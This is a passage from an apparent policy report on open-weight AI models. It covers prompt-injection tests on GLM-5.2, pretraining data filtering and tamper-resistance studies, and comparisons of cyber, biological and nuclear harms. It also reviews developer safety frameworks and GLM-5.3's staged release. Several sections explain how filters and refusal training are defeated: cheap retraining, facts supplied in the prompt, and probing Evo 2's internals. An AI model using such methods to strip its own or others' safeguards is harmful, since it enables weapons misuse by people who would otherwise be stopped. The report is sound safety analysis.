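A safeguard that protects the user is more likely to survive release. CAISI also tested whether hostile text hidden in emails, calendar entries or documents could take control of GLM-5.2 while it worked for a user. None of the 31 public attacks succeeded, although CAISI's own automated system eventually found some that did. Criminals don't want their own AI agents hijacked either, so they have no reason to remove this protection.

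### Removing hazardous text before training

Data filtering removes hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The most detailed public test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the research organisation EleutherAI and AISI. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens, with the same design but different data.

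The full filter had three steps:

1. An existing model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons.
2. A program searched every training document for these terms. It kept any document with fewer than two of them, which accounted for about 92% of the main training data.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, read the remaining documents and removed those it judged hazardous.

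The stricter version skipped the third step and removed every flagged document, which made up 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the data for a shorter final phase. The other version used the classifier in the final phase and removed only about 5% of that phase's data. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

To measure the effect, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, although random guessing among four answers should score 25%. They therefore kept only the 868 questions that other models could not answer from the options alone. They also made a second test of 1,076 questions, in which they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the options side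 by side.

On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions. Their scores for common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension and 53 subjects outside biology did not drop noticeably. At least at this scale, a developer could remove much of the targeted knowledge without making the model worse at unrelated tasks.

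### How long the gap lasts

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by training them on two passes through the same 24,453 documents. This took 10,000 steps, each an adjustment of the weights after a batch of text, and 305 million tokens. The filtered models were still substantially resistant to this training, while earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

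The attack was small in absolute terms, as the researchers acknowledge. Its 10,000 training steps used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training and took 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost $170 at $5 per chip-hour. Someone who can afford that can probably afford many more steps.

The researchers expect that finding good training text would be a bigger obstacle. They note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and think truly dangerous material could be much harder to assemble. That difficulty would stop many individuals, but a capable group would need to do the work only once, because it could then publish the retrained weights.

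A user can defeat the filter more simply by putting the missing facts in the prompt. To test this, the researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when they could see the relevant abstract. An attacker who has the right papers, or whose model can search for them, can therefore get round the filter without any retraining.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model would then add little, since the attacker could read the papers directly. The virology exercise in Zhang and Knight's study offers some support for this, because models gave no measurable advantage once every participant had the key paper. But that paper's abstract contained the answer, which made the exercise a very easy case. A stronger model might combine dozens of papers that a novice could not understand.

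Another method, circuit breaking, prevented the filtered models from using the supplied facts. It trains a model so that hazardous text disrupts its internal processing. Its weaknesses were almost the opposite of data filtering's:

| Attack | Filtered data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the hazardous topic | Substantial resistance for 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
| Further training on unrelated text | Holds | Fails quickly |
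| Missing facts in the prompt | Fails | Holds |
| Further training plus facts in the prompt | Fails | Fails |

The second row shows that a company could disable circuit breaking by accident when it retrains a model on its own documents, and then publish the retrained model. Combining both methods protected against more of the attacks than either did alone, but still failed against the last attack.

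### Training against tampering

Circuit breaking is one of several methods that developers apply after the main training. Another well-known method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), simulates attempts to retrain the model and trains the model to resist them. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was expensive and earlier studies had found serious problems with it. In those studies, TAR resisted retraining poorly, made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

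The researchers also tried teaching the model false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous documents with errors, then mixed these versions into the final training phase. This did not clearly work better than filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

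More recent work intervenes during the main training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the data and also made the model actively worse at predicting the unwanted text. Training normally adjusts the weights, θ, to reduce the loss L, a measure of prediction error. Their method alternates this with steps in the opposite direction:

ordinary step: θ ← θ − η∇L(wanted text)

suppression step: θ ← θ + λ∇L(unwanted text)

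Here ∇L is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η and λ set the size of each step. The test used ordinary medical text in place of hazardous knowledge and measured how much retraining a one-billion-parameter model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. The model needed more than 20 times as much medical text as one protected by filtering alone.

If an attacker needed 20 times as much training as in *Deep Ignorance*, the computing would still cost only about $3,400. But the attacker would also need about six billion tokens of text, and there may not be that much good material on a narrow hazardous subject. Repeating the same text might help, but the model would learn less from each repetition. Suppression can also make the model worse at predicting the text the developer wants to keep. Glarou and Jaggi found that this trade-off improved as models grew.

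Developers can also train a model to store hazardous knowledge in a small group of parameters, which they delete before release. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that one training run can then produce two models, a complete version for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else.

All these methods are limited by the cost of training a comparable model from scratch, since nobody will pay more than that to restore a missing ability. That cost keeps falling. As a hypothetical example, if a safeguard costs $10,000 to defeat today and the price of the necessary computing falls by two thirds every year, defeating it will cost about $370 in three years. Tamper resistance can therefore at best delay misuse, and even $10,000 might not deter a group that could already pay for a laboratory.

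### What is known about larger models

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small even for 2025, and GLM-5.3 has more than 100 times as many parameters. The two main follow-ups on language models in 2026 used smaller models still. Glarou and Jaggi's main result comes from a model with one billion parameters, and Rathi and Radford tested models with up to 1.8 billion parameters in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026).

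Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens out of the training data instead of whole documents. This gave a better balance between removing unwanted knowledge and keeping useful knowledge, and it worked better as the models grew. It also withstood attempts to retrain the model. But they warn against relying on filtering alone, and their results suggest that refusal training adds to the effect.

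Their trend is encouraging, but GLM-5.3 is about 400 times larger than their largest model. Larger models often learn from fewer examples, which could make a missing subject easier to restore. They may also infer some of the missing facts from related material.

The best evidence at larger scale is less encouraging. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini suggested that halving several biology datasets had little effect. This does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, since OpenAI left much of the biology in place, but it does show that a developer can filter its data without making much difference. A useful report on filtering has to include what the model can no longer do and how much retraining it takes to restore those abilities.

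O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering but not published precise details of what they removed or how they evaluated the result. Outsiders can test a published model for gaps in its knowledge, but without those details they can't easily tell whether a gap comes from the filter or from generally weak training in biology.

### What a biology filter leaves behind

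Other researchers had filtered toxic text from training data with worse results. The filtered models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not for general behaviour such as a willingness to help with harmful requests or rudeness, which requires no specialist knowledge.

By that standard, biology is a good candidate for filtering, because a model can write a contract or a computer program without knowing how a virus became more transmissible. But many of the relevant facts also have peaceful uses. WMDP-Bio includes questions about viruses that researchers use to deliver gene therapy, and "pathogen" is one of the terms that can get a document flagged. A filter strict enough to remove most of the dangerous material would probably make a model less useful to people developing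 vaccines or studying outbreaks.

A filtered model can also still give much of the practical help a novice might want. The tasks in the Active Site trial, such as keeping cells alive and assembling DNA, are routine in thousands of laboratories. Removing all knowledge of them would make a model far less useful to biologists. If developers removed only the weapons-related facts, the model could still troubleshoot the same techniques for an attacker. Filtering therefore probably limits help with choosing and planning an attack more than help with laboratory work.

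### Genome models

Some open-weight biological models work with DNA or proteins instead of ordinary language. Evo 2, one of the largest, was trained on genetic sequences from more than 128,000 species to predict the next letter in a sequence. In 2025, scientists used it to help design a virus that infects bacteria, and the virus outperformed a natural one in the laboratory. Such viruses do not infect people. As a precaution, Evo 2's developers left out of its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

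According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Black and colleagues (2025) trained Evo 2 further on the viral genomes excluded from its original training data and improved some of its dual-use abilities. They had no unfiltered version of Evo 2 for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the ability lost to filtering they recovered.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports tests on the version of Evo 2 with seven billion parameters. Further training again appeared able to recover some of the missing ability. The researchers also tried a linear probe, which leaves the model unchanged. A probe is a simple formula that takes the numbers inside the model and estimates something from them:

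estimate = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The researchers took the internal numbers that a model trained on filtered data produced as it processed sequences, and used known examples to fit a formula that makes predictions from those numbers. With this formula, they could predict the effects of mutations and how virulent a virus was about as well as with a model trained without filtering.

Evo 2 had therefore learned patterns from the DNA of other organisms that also apply to the excluded viruses. The exclusion hid some of this ability but did not remove it. However, being able to predict how harmful an existing virus is does not mean being able to design a new one, and a designer would still need a laboratory to make and test it.

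Evo 2 is also easier to retrain than a language model in one respect, because scientists share viral genomes in public databases. An attacker would not have to write or buy that training data. For language models, O'Brien and colleagues hoped that attackers would struggle to assemble the missing text.

Most biological AI models are openly available and few have any safeguards, so Evo 2's developers were more careful than most. Because people can restore some of what a developer removes, checks by the companies that make DNA remain important for these models.

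### Hacking as a general skill

Data filtering works much less well against hacking. A model has to understand what a program does and notice where it could go wrong before it can find a flaw, and it has to write code, run it and fix its mistakes to build an exploit. Programmers want models to do all of these things, so filtering out what teaches them would also make a model less useful for ordinary programming. The gpt-oss tests also suggest that hacking depends on general skills, since most of the model's failures at it had little to do with security.

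The facts an attacker needs may also be too new for any training set. For example, the fixes that GLM-5.3 used against Firefox did not exist when Z.AI trained the model, so filtering the training data could not have removed them. O'Brien and colleagues found the same weakness when they put missing biology facts in the prompt, but in hacking, giving the model missing information is a routine part of the work.

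Moonshot tried to reduce the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model still matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, which shows how difficult it is to separate the two kinds of skill. The reduction may have had some effect, but Moonshot has not released a version without it for comparison.

Some hacking ability comes from specialised practice, which a developer can leave out of training. The further training that turned GLM-5.2 into the much stronger GLM-5.3 included such practice, and ordinary criminals would probably struggle to repeat it.

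Leaving out the practice might therefore delay some attackers, but probably not for long if they had a developer's resources. It would also make the model less useful to defenders, who need to test whether a suspected flaw is real and whether a fix works. A biology filter can go unnoticed by most users, but a hacking filter would affect many of the programmers companies build these models for.

### Nuclear secrets and ordinary engineering

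The most sensitive facts about nuclear weapon design are classified under secrecy law, so most of them are probably missing from training data collected from the public internet. Developers don't need refusals or filters to withhold facts that a model hasn't learned.

However, a lot of useful material is public, including the physics that the Nth Country Experiment relied on. Removing it all would also remove knowledge that people need for nuclear power, medicine and arms control.

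Secrecy makes a more selective filter hard to build. O'Brien and colleagues could start from a collection of biology documents that other researchers had assembled. An AI company has no equivalent collection of classified weapon designs, and it may not know which combinations of public facts are sensitive. A list of terms to remove could itself reveal which information is sensitive. The warning signs that the US nuclear security agency prepared for Anthropic's classifier might help, since a developer could in principle use them to screen training documents as well as conversations.

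A filter would be less effective against governments, the users most likely to get past the material barrier. A state can put its own secret documents in the prompt or retrain the model on them. Much of what it needs is ordinary engineering, such as designing fast-spinning machinery, working with metals or finding suppliers. As with hacking, a developer can't remove this knowledge without making the model worse at legitimate work. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's nuclear filtering for gpt-oss made any difference.

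Filtering also does little to protect against radiological devices, where advice could matter more to terrorists. The basic facts about radioactive sources and their dangers appear in safety guidance for hospitals and factories, which nobody would want to filter out.

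## How the possible harms compare in size, frequency and recovery

The value of a safeguard depends on the harm it prevents. Criminals break into thousands of organisations every year, and most victims recover. No terrorist has yet started an epidemic or set off a nuclear weapon, but either could kill more people at once than any known cyberattack. A simple average puts such different dangers on one scale:

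expected annual harm = attempts per year × chance of success × loss per success

Publishing a model's weights could lead more people to attempt an attack, help more of them succeed, or increase the damage each success does.

### Equal averages, different worst cases

All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected annual harm |
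|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent attacks | 10,000 | 10% | $5 million | $5 billion |
| Rare catastrophe | 0.1 (one every ten years) | 1% | $5 trillion | $5 billion |

If the frequent attacks succeed or fail independently, about 900 to 1,100 of them will succeed in almost any year, at a total cost of $4.5 billion to $5.5 billion. The rare attack costs nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and $5 trillion in the other one, so nobody can budget for it the way companies can budget for the frequent attacks.

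The ranking also depends on the rare attack's chance of success, which is very hard to know. If that chance is 2% instead of 1%, the expected harm doubles to $10 billion. If it is 0.5%, the expected harm falls to $2.5 billion, half that of the frequent attacks. Experience won't show which figure is right, because 30 years would pass without a catastrophe 97% of the time at 1% and 94% of the time at 2%. A twofold error about the frequent attacks would be obvious within a year.

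### What past events have cost

| Event | Deliberate attack? | Estimated harm |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | Yes | $4 billion |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Yes | $10 billion |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Yes | £1.9 billion |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Yes | 5 deaths, 17 other people ill |
| COVID-19, first three years | No | about 20 million deaths |
| Hiroshima, 1945 | Yes, in war | about 70,000 to 140,000 deaths |

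Russian military intelligence aimed the NotPetya malware at Ukraine, but it spread to large companies around the world. The estimate of its cost comes from the US government, and the estimate for WannaCry, a similar outbreak a few weeks earlier, comes from the risk-modelling firm Cyence. Johansmeyer, who used to run a business that estimates insurance losses, collected both figures in a database of "cyber catastrophes", meaning attacks that hit many companies and cost at least $800 million in 2023 dollars.

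The database lists 21 such events since 1998, with a total cost of $310.4 billion. NotPetya cost less than the average. The two largest were the email worms MyDoom (2004), at about $67 billion, and SoBig (2003), at about $65 billion. The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* extends the total to $326.4 billion by the end of 2024. Natural disasters cost about as much in 2024 alone, at $318 billion according to an article in War on the Rocks. This comparison is rough, since the slides *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026) put natural losses for that year at $635.8 billion.

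Johansmeyer concludes that people exaggerate the danger of a cyber catastrophe, because 93% of the losses he counts date from 1998 to 2008. He acknowledges that many of the estimates come from news sites and company blogs that don't explain their methods. Two old worms, SoBig and MyDoom, make up 42% of his total, so the apparent decline in losses depends heavily on poorly documented figures for them.

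The database also leaves out attacks on single companies, which may cost more in total. German companies lost between €211 billion and €270.8 billion in twelve months to data theft, industrial espionage and sabotage, according to an industry survey that Hinton (2026) describes in *German Cyber Attack Losses Now Come With A Range*. That is close to Johansmeyer's worldwide total for 25 years. The survey's categories may include more than hacking, and only 67% of the companies could confirm a successful attack, down from 87% a year earlier. The €270.8 billion figure includes attacks that companies suspected but couldn't prove. The US Council of Economic Advisers estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the US $57 billion to $109 billion in 2016.

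A typical incident is far smaller. The average data breach costs $4.99 million and the average AI-enabled one $6 million, according to IBM (2026), though criminals who use AI may also choose richer targets. Costs can also spread beyond the victim. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover stopped the carmaker's production for several weeks and affected more than 5,000 British organisations, mainly through lost manufacturing, according to the Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025).

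The Binance theft of October 2026 may have been larger than WannaCry. The only figure for it, $6.3 billion, comes from a tweet that Mark (2026) reposted in *Black October is causing billions in damages per PER DAY*, and a tweet is poor evidence. A theft also transfers money, whereas NotPetya destroyed working systems. Ordinary failures can cost as much as attacks. CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) puts the American cost of that autumn's technology outages, including one at Microsoft, at more than $6 billion.

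Nobody has a reliable count of attacks to put into the formula. Stevenson (2026), in *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge*, reports that ransomware gangs named 7,561 organisations on their websites in the first nine months of 2026, mostly victims who refused to pay. That was about 40% more than a year earlier, but American breach reports fell by 16% in the first half of the year. The security company Check Point counted 2,550 attempted attacks a week on the average organisation in October. Many of these were automated scans, so the count depends almost entirely on how an attempt is defined.

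The 2001 anthrax letters are a poor guide to the harm a contagious virus could do, because anthrax does not normally spread from person to person. COVID-19 shows how many people a virus can kill, but it was not an attack. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) finds that historical data imply an average of roughly 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people reduces this to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million, so the average depends on how likely one thinks such epidemics are.

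Hiroshima gives only a rough idea of what one bomb would do today. A terrorist's device might be weaker and would probably explode at ground level, but a modern city centre could have more people in it. The chance of such an attack is more uncertain than the toll. Righetti notes that Bunn and Mueller, two specialists on nuclear terrorism, used similar models but reached vastly different conclusions.

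Comparing financial losses with deaths requires putting a dollar value on a life. Righetti uses about $8.75 million, a figure from the US disaster agency. At that value, the losses from NotPetya equal about 1,100 deaths, which is far more than the anthrax letters caused but very few compared with a pandemic.

### Recovery, attribution and deterrence

| | Hacking | Contagious virus | Nuclear weapon |
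|---|---|---|---|
| Capable actors | Many criminals and states | Perhaps 89,000 individuals, plus states | A few states, or a group with stolen material |
| Spread | Minutes to hours between connected machines | Weeks to months between people | Blast in seconds, fallout over hours and days |
| Recovery | Often days to months | Vaccines take months, and deaths are permanent | Years of rebuilding, and deaths are permanent |
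| Attribution | Often slow or never public | Investigators must first rule out a natural outbreak | Few possible sources of the material |
| Deterrence | Weak | Stronger for states than for terrorists | Strong for states, weak for terrorists |

Righetti estimates that 89,000 people could make a known virus without anyone stopping them, with a 90% range of 23,000 to 405,000. Very few of them would want to, and he puts the chance that any lone attacker tries in a given year at about 1%. In hacking, by contrast, money gives many capable people a reason to attack every day.

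Attacks on computers can spread fast. Stevenson cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to start moving through a network after getting in. An epidemic leaves more time to respond, but the deaths it causes are permanent, while computer systems can be restored from backups. War on the Rocks calls this reversibility a natural limit on cyber losses. In 2015, for example, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by operating equipment by hand. Some cyber harms can't be reversed, such as the theft of medical records.

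Governments can threaten to punish an attacker only if they can identify the attacker. The US and Britain publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, almost eight months after the attack. Meyer (2018) reports in *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’* that the White House warned of "international consequences". Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) says such statements used to be rare because naming a foreign government was risky and seemed to demand a response. Barack Obama had made only three as president.

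Biological attacks can be even harder to trace. When doctors diagnosed the first anthrax case in October 2001, American officials described it as isolated and possibly natural. The FBI took almost seven years to name the scientist it believed had mailed the anthrax letters. A state has another reason to avoid a contagious weapon, because the disease could spread to its own people. That risk would not deter a group that wants as many deaths as possible. The threat of nuclear retaliation likewise deters governments much more than terrorists, who may have no territory to strike.

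Open-weight models weaken deterrence most in hacking and biology. The models' developers have no record of what an attacker asked, but in a nuclear case investigators would still have the nuclear material to trace.

### Whether hacking could kill on a large scale

Counting only financial losses understates the harm from hacking. In October 2026, a cyberattack forced Community Medical Center in Nebraska to send critical patients elsewhere and keep its records on paper, though its emergency room stayed open (DysruptionHub, *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska*, 2026). If a patient dies after a longer ambulance journey, doctors may never be able to tell whether the delay caused the death, so such deaths rarely appear in cyberattack statistics.

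A hospital that loses its systems can send patients to other hospitals, but this fails when many hospitals lose their systems at once. A long power failure would be worse, because water supplies, pharmacies and home medical equipment also need electricity. If a hypothetical attack disrupted 500 hospitals and caused 20 extra deaths at each, 10,000 people would die.

The hypothetical comparison of frequent and rare attacks assumed that each attack succeeded or failed independently, but thousands of organisations rely on the same software. Canvas, a teaching platform that criminals breached in April 2026, serves more than 8,000 institutions, according to its owner. If one new exploit made all 10,000 of the "frequent" attacks succeed in the same year, the loss would be $50 billion instead of $5 billion. A model that finds flaws in widely used software could therefore cause more ordinary break-ins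 and also make a mass failure more likely.

In a 2017 scenario, the insurance market Lloyd's estimated that such a failure could cost the United States up to $121.4 billion (Shen, 2017, *A Single Extreme Cyberattack Could Cost the U.S. More than Hurricane Katrina*). The American Academy of Actuaries says estimates for extreme cyber events can differ tenfold depending on assumptions about factors such as recovery. The reinsurer Swiss Re considers extreme losses that hit many companies at once too large for private insurers to cover (Hinton, 2026, *Swiss Re*).

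No known cyberattack has killed nearly as many people as a pandemic or a nuclear explosion, and there is good reason to expect a smaller worst case because the damage can be repaired. That reason is weaker for hospitals and power systems than for office computers, because some people who depend on hospitals and electricity can't wait for repairs.

### What forecasters expect from AI and biology

Because there are no past cases to count, researchers have asked experts to estimate probabilities. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute and one of the largest of its kind, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of predicting world events. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, and how various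 developments would change that chance.

| Condition | Median expert's estimate for one year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

If the risk stayed constant, 0.3% a year would mean a 3% chance over ten years, and 1.5% a year would mean 14%.

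The safeguards in the last row are a requirement to keep the most advanced models closed, measures against jailbreaks, and a legal duty on DNA companies to screen customers and orders. Releasing even one open-weight model of the same ability would defeat the first two but leave screening in place. The requirement to keep models closed would therefore have to bind every leading developer.

The experts thought the full set of safeguards would cut the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points. That would save an average of 850 lives a year if each epidemic killed 100,000 people, or 170,000 if each were as deadly as COVID-19. It is unclear how much of this benefit would come from keeping models closed, because the 0.4% estimate assumes all the safeguards are in place together.

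There are good reasons not to rely on these numbers. Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers would have put the risk at about 1.5% from then on. Yet when the Forecasting Research Institute later surveyed 77 experts and superforecasters in connection with the Active Site trial, the median estimate was again 0.3%. The question in this survey was slightly broader and also covered outbreaks that cost $1 trillion, so the estimate should have been higher if anything. The two surveys had different participants, but the contrast suggests that the 1.5% was more a reaction to a striking hypothetical than a settled view of the risk.

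The forecasters in the second survey also disagreed widely. The middle half of their estimates of the outbreak risk ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Knowledge of the subject did not make people better at predicting the trial. The median virologist expected 40% of novices with AI to complete the core laboratory tasks and the median superforecaster expected 16%, but only 5% did. After seeing the results, the forecasters who returned lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk only slightly, to 0.2%. Their definition of "human-caused" includes laboratory accidents, so the estimates cover more than terrorism.

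Righetti's model estimates how many people could make a virus, how many of them would be stopped, how many would try, how often the virus would spread and how many people would die. It covers only individuals and very small groups. In its main scenario, AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make influenza virus and helps them plan an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year (90% range: 1,200 to 305,000). Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave a median estimate of 8,000 for the same scenario.

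Righetti's published estimates of 2,000 and 14,000 deaths are probably too low given his model's own assumptions. He assumes about 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, and multiplying this by his probabilities gives 3,750 and about 26,000 deaths. The published figures appear to be the medians of his simulations, but an expected value is a mean, and a few enormous epidemics pull the mean well above the median.

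Righetti used the first survey to check some of his assumptions, so the two studies' similar results do not independently support each other. No trial, including Active Site's, has shown the effect that his main scenario assumes. These studies are more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for deciding whether to release a particular model.

### Weighing deaths against the benefits of openness

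Some people who worry mainly about humans losing control of AI argue that publishing a model could be right even if it helped amateurs make biological weapons. They accept that the release would slightly raise the chance of a pandemic and so, on average, cause deaths. But researchers outside the large AI companies could retrain the model, study its internal workings and test safety methods on it, and the public would learn what AI can do. If this made a takeover by AI slightly less likely, it might prevent more deaths than the misuse would cause.

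A simple calculation seems to favour release. Suppose the release causes 100,000 expected deaths a year, about eight times the increase in Righetti's headline figures, and an AI takeover would kill all 8.2 billion people on Earth. The release would prevent as many expected deaths as it causes if each year of availability lowered the chance of a takeover by one in 82,000.

Nobody can measure a change that small, or even be sure of its direction. Published weights also help outsiders build more capable systems, which could make a takeover more likely. If the release raised the chance of a takeover by one in 82,000, the expected deaths would double. So the argument depends almost entirely on a judgement about whether openness helps or harms safety overall.

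The research benefit may also be smaller than it seems, because researchers could get much of it in other ways. Developers could let vetted researchers retrain and inspect closed models, and many safety experiments can be done on published models that are too weak to help someone make a virus. Supporters of openness can fairly reply that a company would then decide who may study its product, and might turn away its critics. Results from a weak model also may not hold for a strong one.

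Another objection is that a company would be accepting the risk of a pandemic on behalf of people who had no say. This also applies to closed models, since they can fail, but their developers can at least change course when they see harm.

Openness also has everyday benefits, such as privacy, lower costs and freedom from a single supplier. Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths a year in his scenario at about $100 billion, or around 0.1% of the world's annual economic output. Open-weight models might plausibly be worth that much, but the comparison should count only benefits that closed models can't provide.

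The case for releasing model weights gets weaker as models improve. When Righetti assumes that AI can also help discover new viruses, expected deaths rise to about 50,000 a year, but the research benefits may not grow. Filtering hazardous biology out of the training data would improve the balance of benefits to harms, since the model would still be useful for most safety research.

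## How developers and governments set limits on release

Developers mostly decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to publish. The largest have written frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has one. All the frameworks below cover biological weapons, but they differ on hacking and nuclear weapons.

| Framework | Biological and chemical weapons | Hacking | Nuclear and radiological weapons |
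|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes | Yes | Under study only |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Yes | No formal threshold | No formal threshold |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Yes, within CBRN | Yes | Yes, within CBRN |
| Meta, February 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, tests of 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had a single CBRN category. The 2025 revision still tracks chemical and biological weapons but moves nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of risks for further research. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI says the risks on the research list do not yet meet these criteria, but it does not say which one nuclear weapons fail. The problem is more likely to be measurability than severity, because realistic test questions would involve classified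 information. Nuclear weapons may also fail the "net new" criterion, because the scarcity of fissile material makes it harder to argue that a model adds a new danger.

Meta's 2025 framework used nearly the same criteria and also left out nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's framework has no separate nuclear threshold because it groups nuclear weapons with chemical, biological and radiological ones (CBRN).

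Anthropic used a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons until this year, and left the nuclear testing to the US nuclear security agency. Its February 2026 policy sets weapons thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons. The policy also had no formal threshold for hacking in April, when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. This is one of the best-known decisions to hold back a model for that reason, and Anthropic said its policy had not required it.

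These frameworks affect open-weight releases mainly through their general requirements. At OpenAI, a model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so gpt-oss had to stay below High even after hostile training. For biology, OpenAI defines High by comparison with the tools available in 2021, so the baseline doesn't rise with each new release. DeepMind recommends protecting the weights of a model that reaches its CBRN or hacking level against theft, which would be pointless if DeepMind had already published them. Meta's 2025 framework addresses release more directly. It rules out releasing a model that gives significant uplift towards a catastrophe, but allows the release of a moderate-risk model with safeguards.

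Z.AI's framework, which it wrote with Concordia AI, recommends measuring what a well-resourced attacker could get from a retrained model. A company's framework does not bind its competitors, and the company can rewrite it.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after testing and strengthening the model's safeguards. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who said he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as the reason for such a delay. Wagner took this as a sign that Chinese developers' risk management was maturing. Concordia AI helped to write Z.AI's framework, so it is not a neutral observer.

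During the delay, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Z.AI described three protections: systems that screen requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is part of the weights. Z.AI also planned to limit the most sensitive functions to verified users, though Axios reports that the company acknowledged it could not enforce such limits once the weights were public.

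Most accounts date the release of the weights to 28 August. *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method*, an article from the Italian company Noze, gives the date as 25 August, which would shorten the delay to eleven days.

Two weeks was long enough to try known jailbreaks, correct obvious weaknesses and warn other companies, but far too short to repair the software flaws that Z.AI's models had found. Z.AI had disclosed 53 of the 2,436 flaws at the time of the announcement and was keeping the other 2,383 under embargo, according to the news digest baeke.info (2026). Fixing those 2,383 within two weeks would have meant about 170 repairs a day across many separate projects.

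It was also too short for much outside scrutiny. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, and Anthropic published its own on 29 September, when anyone could already download the weights. The British and American institutes had assessed Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, before its weights were public, so outside testing can come first. Z.AI had also announced its timetable before finishing its tests, so delaying the release after a bad result would have meant breaking a public promise.

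### What the licence covers

Z.AI published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the software. For GLM-5.3 it added one condition, which *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) quotes in full. A company that runs a "Model as a Service" business must pass Z.AI's security review before using the model commercially if it and its affiliates together have had revenue above $10 billion in any twelve consecutive months. Z.AI decides, within reason, what the review involves. The licence doesn't define "affiliates", so a smaller company with a large investor may not know whether it is covered.

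According to the Noze article, the condition covers companies that give others substantial control over running or retraining the model. It does not cover services that only pass requests to another host, or products that use the model for specific features.

The clause could help if Z.AI used the review to make the biggest cloud companies watch for misuse. But the clause doesn't cover smaller hosts, and none of the hosts Epoch AI used for its Firefox experiment questioned the work. A criminal who runs a private copy also has little reason to obey a licence.

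The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash came out under the ordinary MIT licence. By 2 September people had downloaded it 441,348 times, and the full model 94,403 times. Z.AI's model card later showed about 410,000 downloads of the full model in a month, along with 37 compressed versions. These figures show how quickly copies spread beyond any licensor's control, although they don't measure the number of users, since one person can download a model many times.

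A security review also gives Z.AI some power over large companies that might sell its model for less. Brand and Lambert describe a wider move among leading Chinese developers towards restrictive licences. Moonshot's licence requires companies that host or retrain Kimi K3 for customers to make a commercial agreement. Google and Meta have moved the other way, to the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

### Critics and rivals

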